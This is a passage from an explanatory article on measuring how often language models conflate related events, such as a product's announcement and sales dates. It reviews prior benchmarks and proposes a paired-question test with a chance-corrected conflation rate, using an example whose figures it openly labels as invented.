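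*NewsReader at SemEval-2018 Task 5* (Vossen, 2018) describes a system that treated two articles as reports of the same incident if they had the same date and type of event and shared one place and one participant. If no names matched, a word such as "girl" or "person" could count as the shared participant, so the system could easily merge two unconnected shootings in one city on one day. The system also assumed that each article covered a single incident, although about 8% of the marked mentions in the Gun Violence Corpus refer to some other incident.

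Even so, false merges were probably not its main problem. Its root-mean-square error on event counts, which gives large errors extra weight, was 44, while the correct answers averaged about four. An undercount can't be off by more than the correct answer, so errors that large were almost certainly overcounts.

### Planting the confusion

Some newer tests plant a likely mistake in a text, so the evaluator knows in advance what to look for. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, had a language model write fictional financial texts of about 500 words. Each was meant to trigger one of ten kinds of error when another model summarised it. Three kinds are close to event conflation:

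- Temporal confusion: the text tells events out of order, with at least four dates, and mixes actions that were planned, deferred, completed or reversed.
- Merging claims: the text puts similar statements side by side. For example, a bank expands its equities desk in London and opens a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt, and a summary might say it expanded both businesses in both cities.
- Omission of qualifiers: the text hedges its important claims, so that a summary might turn "may acquire" into "will acquire".

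Pawar and colleagues also generated easy control texts without traps. These texts are simpler in other ways, with clear sentences and only four to six facts, so a model might make fewer errors on them even if it never confused events. A better control would match the trap texts in length, number of dates and style, and differ only in how similar the events are.

The study used these texts to test ways of detecting hallucinations in general, so its results do not measure conflation. However, in 99% of cases where a model's summary contained a hallucination, the program classified all of the model's sampled summaries of that text as having the same meaning. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model giving different answers when it is wrong. The figure may exaggerate how consistent the errors were, because the program compared whole summaries, and a single wrong date would probably change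 the similarity score very little.

In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) planted errors in scientific answers from Reddit. A model negated a statement or replaced a term with a wrong one, such as "DNA" with "RNA", and people checked the results. Each of the 1,001 items has the exact position of the error marked, which allows separate scores for judging whether an answer contains an error, finding the error, and correcting a replaced term once its position is known.

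In *ReFACT*, GPT-4o judged 67% of the answers correctly but located only 47% of the replaced terms and corrected 28%. Llama 3.3 70B judged answers equally well but located only 13% of the replaced terms. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that a model noticed the mistake. The same scoring would work for event conflation, which *ReFACT* does not cover, such as a text that gives a treaty's signing date as its ratification date. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) uses a similar scheme for documents that change over time, recording separately whether a model finds the altered element and whether its correction is right.

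Such a test would show whether a model can detect a conflation that somebody else planted. To measure how often the model conflates events itself, an evaluator has to classify the errors in its answers. *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026), a medical study in which models extracted timelines from hospital discharge summaries, has a useful rule for this. An erroneous event is a distortion if it is a version, however distorted, of a statement in the summary, and an invention if there is no such statement. The rubric has a separate code for a conditional or hypothetical event presented as one that occurred.

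Under this rule, any wrong date for the start of Vision Pro sales is a distortion, whether it is June 2023 or August 2022. The evaluator must therefore also check whether the wrong date belongs to the counterpart event.

### Asking about both events

A paired test could combine these ideas. Nobody seems to have tried the design proposed below, and the results in its examples are invented.

For each pair of related events, the evaluator asks two questions that differ only in the words that identify the event. One question could be "In which month and year did Apple announce the Vision Pro?" and the other "In which month and year did Apple begin selling the Vision Pro?" The model answers them in separate conversations, because seeing both would reveal that there are two dates to keep apart.

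If a test asks for the date of both events in each pair, a model that always gives the better-known event's date gets 50% of the questions right. Giving credit only when both answers in a pair are correct lowers its score to zero, which makes the failure easier to detect than it is from ordinary accuracy.

The pair score still doesn't isolate conflation, because a model also fails a pair when it simply doesn't know one of the dates. If a model answered 80% of questions correctly and its errors fell at random, it would get only 64% of pairs right without confusing any events. The wrong dates themselves are more informative:

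| Answer for the announcement | Answer for the start of sales | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | February 2024 | Both correct |
| June 2023 | June 2023 | Stage confusion, with the announcement date used twice |
| February 2024 | February 2024 | Stage confusion, with the sales date used twice |
| February 2024 | June 2023 | The two dates are swapped |
| June 2023 | August 2022 | An error without conflation |

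### The conflation rate

Some answers will match the counterpart's date by luck. To estimate how many, the evaluator can choose a comparison event for each question. This should be an unrelated event of the same kind as the counterpart, with a date about as far from the correct answer. For the question about Vision Pro sales, it could be another company's product announcement in May or July 2023. The conflation rate is then:

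conflation rate = (answers with the counterpart's date − answers with the comparison event's date) / all answers

Suppose a model answers 400 questions about 200 pairs and gets 100 wrong. Of the wrong answers, 45 give the counterpart's date and 5 give the comparison event's date. Subtracting the 5 from the 45 leaves about 40 answers attributable to conflation, a rate of 40/400, or 10%. The other 60 wrong answers would need another explanation.

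With p for the share of answers that match the counterpart, q for the share that match the comparison event and n for the number of answers, the standard error is:

√((p + q − (p − q)²) / n)

In the example, this is 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6.7% to 13.3%. The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but a model's two answers about the same pair may be related. The evaluator can account for this by resampling whole pairs. At worst, the interval would widen to about 5% to 15%.

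A test of this size could show that a model conflates events, but it could not reliably rank two models with rates of 8% and 10%. Narrowing the margin of error to one percentage point would take about 4,400 answers. Using several comparison events for each question would also improve precision, since five chance matches are too few for a precise estimate.

The closest published measure comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They study cases in which a model answers a question about a less common fact with the answer that belongs to a more common one. For instance, when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the author of a paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title, it named the author of a different, better-known paper on scaling laws. Their relative hallucination rate is:

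R = HR / RR

HR is how often the model answers the question about the less common fact with the answer to the more common one. RR is how often it answers the question about the more common fact correctly. Dividing HR by RR adjusts for how often the model knows the more common answer, since it can hardly misapply an answer it has not learned.

In the invented example, suppose 38 of the 45 counterpart matches came from the 200 questions about the lesser-known events, and the model dated 85% of the better-known events correctly. HR would then be 19% and R about 22%. This measure does not subtract chance matches. That hardly matters in their main experiments, where the answers were arbitrary words from a large vocabulary, but it matters more for product launches, which have a limited number of plausible months.

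### Controls

How famous the events are probably affects the result a great deal. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements in which one fact appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as its competitor. The hallucination rate rose linearly with the logarithm of that ratio. A test that pairs famous events with obscure ones should therefore produce more conflation than one that pairs equally famous events.

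An evaluator could include both kinds of pair and report each direction separately. In the example, the model gave the counterpart's date in 19% of answers about the lesser-known events but only 3.5% of answers about the better-known ones. Fame is hard to measure exactly because most companies don't publish their models' training text. Wikipedia page views could serve as a rough substitute.

The evaluator also needs to control the wording of the questions. In the same experiments, hallucinations became more common as the shared part of a question grew longer relative to the distinguishing part. GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box would be alive, but answered 50% when a longer description surrounded the word "dead". In "When did the United States ratify the Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change?", only "ratify"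 distinguishes the question from one about the signing. Shortening the treaty's name to "the Kyoto Protocol" might produce fewer errors. Models that compare events also rely on shared words, so the evaluator should keep the amount of shared wording similar across pairs or vary it deliberately.

The rate also rose with model size, but the largest models had only 13 billion parameters and the training text was artificial, so this is weak evidence that today's much larger models conflate events more.

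Small errors in answers about time are common. *Time to Revist Exact Match* (2025) mentions earlier research in which a high share of the wrong answers to questions about durations were off by exactly one. If two events are a month apart, a model that is off by a month can give the other event's date without confusing the two events. A comparison event separated by the same amount of time corrects for this on average, but results for short and long gaps should still be reported separately. The question must also ask for a date exact enough to tell the two events apart.

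Some pairs should include an event that never happened. For example, the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in November 1998 but never ratified it, so a model that gives "November 1998" as the ratification date would be giving the date of the signing. The test would also need countries that did ratify the treaty, such as Canada, which signed in April 1998 and ratified in December 2002. Otherwise, a model could do well by always answering that the country never ratified it. All these questions should use the same wording, such as "In which month and year, if ever, did Canada ratify the Kyoto Protocol?", so that the phrasing doesn't reveal the answer.

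Pawar and colleagues use a similar design in another test, where models answer five questions about a long document. One set includes a question about how many employees a company had in the Asia-Pacific region at the end of 2023, and then the same question about 2025, which the document does not cover. Repeating the 2023 figure is an instance confusion. However, the unanswerable question is always last. Varying its position would prevent a model from benefiting from the pattern.

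Models can also decline to answer. If the 400 answers in the example came from 500 questions, the conflation rate would be 10% of answers but 8% of questions. An evaluator should report both, because a model can reduce its errors per question by declining more often. Conflation as a share of wrong answers, 40% in the example, is also useful, but it can rise while a model improves if the model's other errors fall faster.

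Finally, people have to check the labels. Matching a short answer to a date is mostly mechanical, but at least two people should independently confirm that each pair consists of distinct events and that the dates are right, because annotators can disagree. Pairs of annotators for *ReFACT* agreed in only 73% of cases on whether a planted error met the rules.

For longer answers, someone also has to decide whether a passage confuses two events, and high overall agreement can hide disagreement about rare errors. In *CliniCIRCA*, only about 4% of 15,891 extracted events were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the automated judge's agreement with people was 0.986 for correct events but 0.669 for errors. The error totals were also misleading, because people found 608 errors in dates and time labels and the judge found 602, yet the judge missed 169 of the 175 errors in which a model had attached a date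 to background facts such as a patient's usual medication. An evaluator should therefore measure agreement on the conflation label itself.

### Whether a match shows the cause

An answer that gives the counterpart's date could still come from a website's mistake, or from a model that knows only one date for the Vision Pro. The comparison event does not correct for this, because a model is less likely to connect another company's announcement with the Vision Pro. The 10% in the example is therefore best read as the rate of apparent conflation beyond what lucky guesses would produce, and some of it may come from missing knowledge.

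The simplest additional probe is to ask for both dates in one question. If the model now gives both correctly, missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation for its earlier error. If it gives June 2023 for both events, it may have merged them or may have learned only one of the dates.

Another probe is to hide the words that distinguish the events. Zhang, Li and colleagues hide parts of a question and compare the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers with and without those parts. If hiding "begin selling" barely changes the probabilities, those words had little influence on the answer. The researchers also tried a remedy that reduces the probability of answers that would be likely without the distinguishing words. On one of their tasks, which concerned time, it raised the accuracy of a small Llama 2 model from 41% to 65%. The remedy changed only how the model's output was selected,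 so the improvement suggests that the model often had the right answer available but the shared wording made another answer more probable.

When a model answers from documents, an evaluator can change the documents. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) reports that swapping the roles of the dates shown to five models reduced their scores by 32 to 53 percentage points, and that the models more often gave the answer that belonged to the earlier date. For the Vision Pro, the evaluator could alter an article to move the announcement from June to April. If the model's answer about the start of sales also changes to April, it must be taking that answer from the announcement. This would be strong evidence that the model conflates the two events when reading, but it would reveal little about answers from memory.

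Evidence about memory is easier to get from models trained for the purpose. Zhang, Li and colleagues included only true statements in their artificial training text, so their models could not have copied the errors from a false source. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) traces how competing facts influence a model's answer through the components that pass information between words. This tracing requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators don't have for the leading commercial chatbots.
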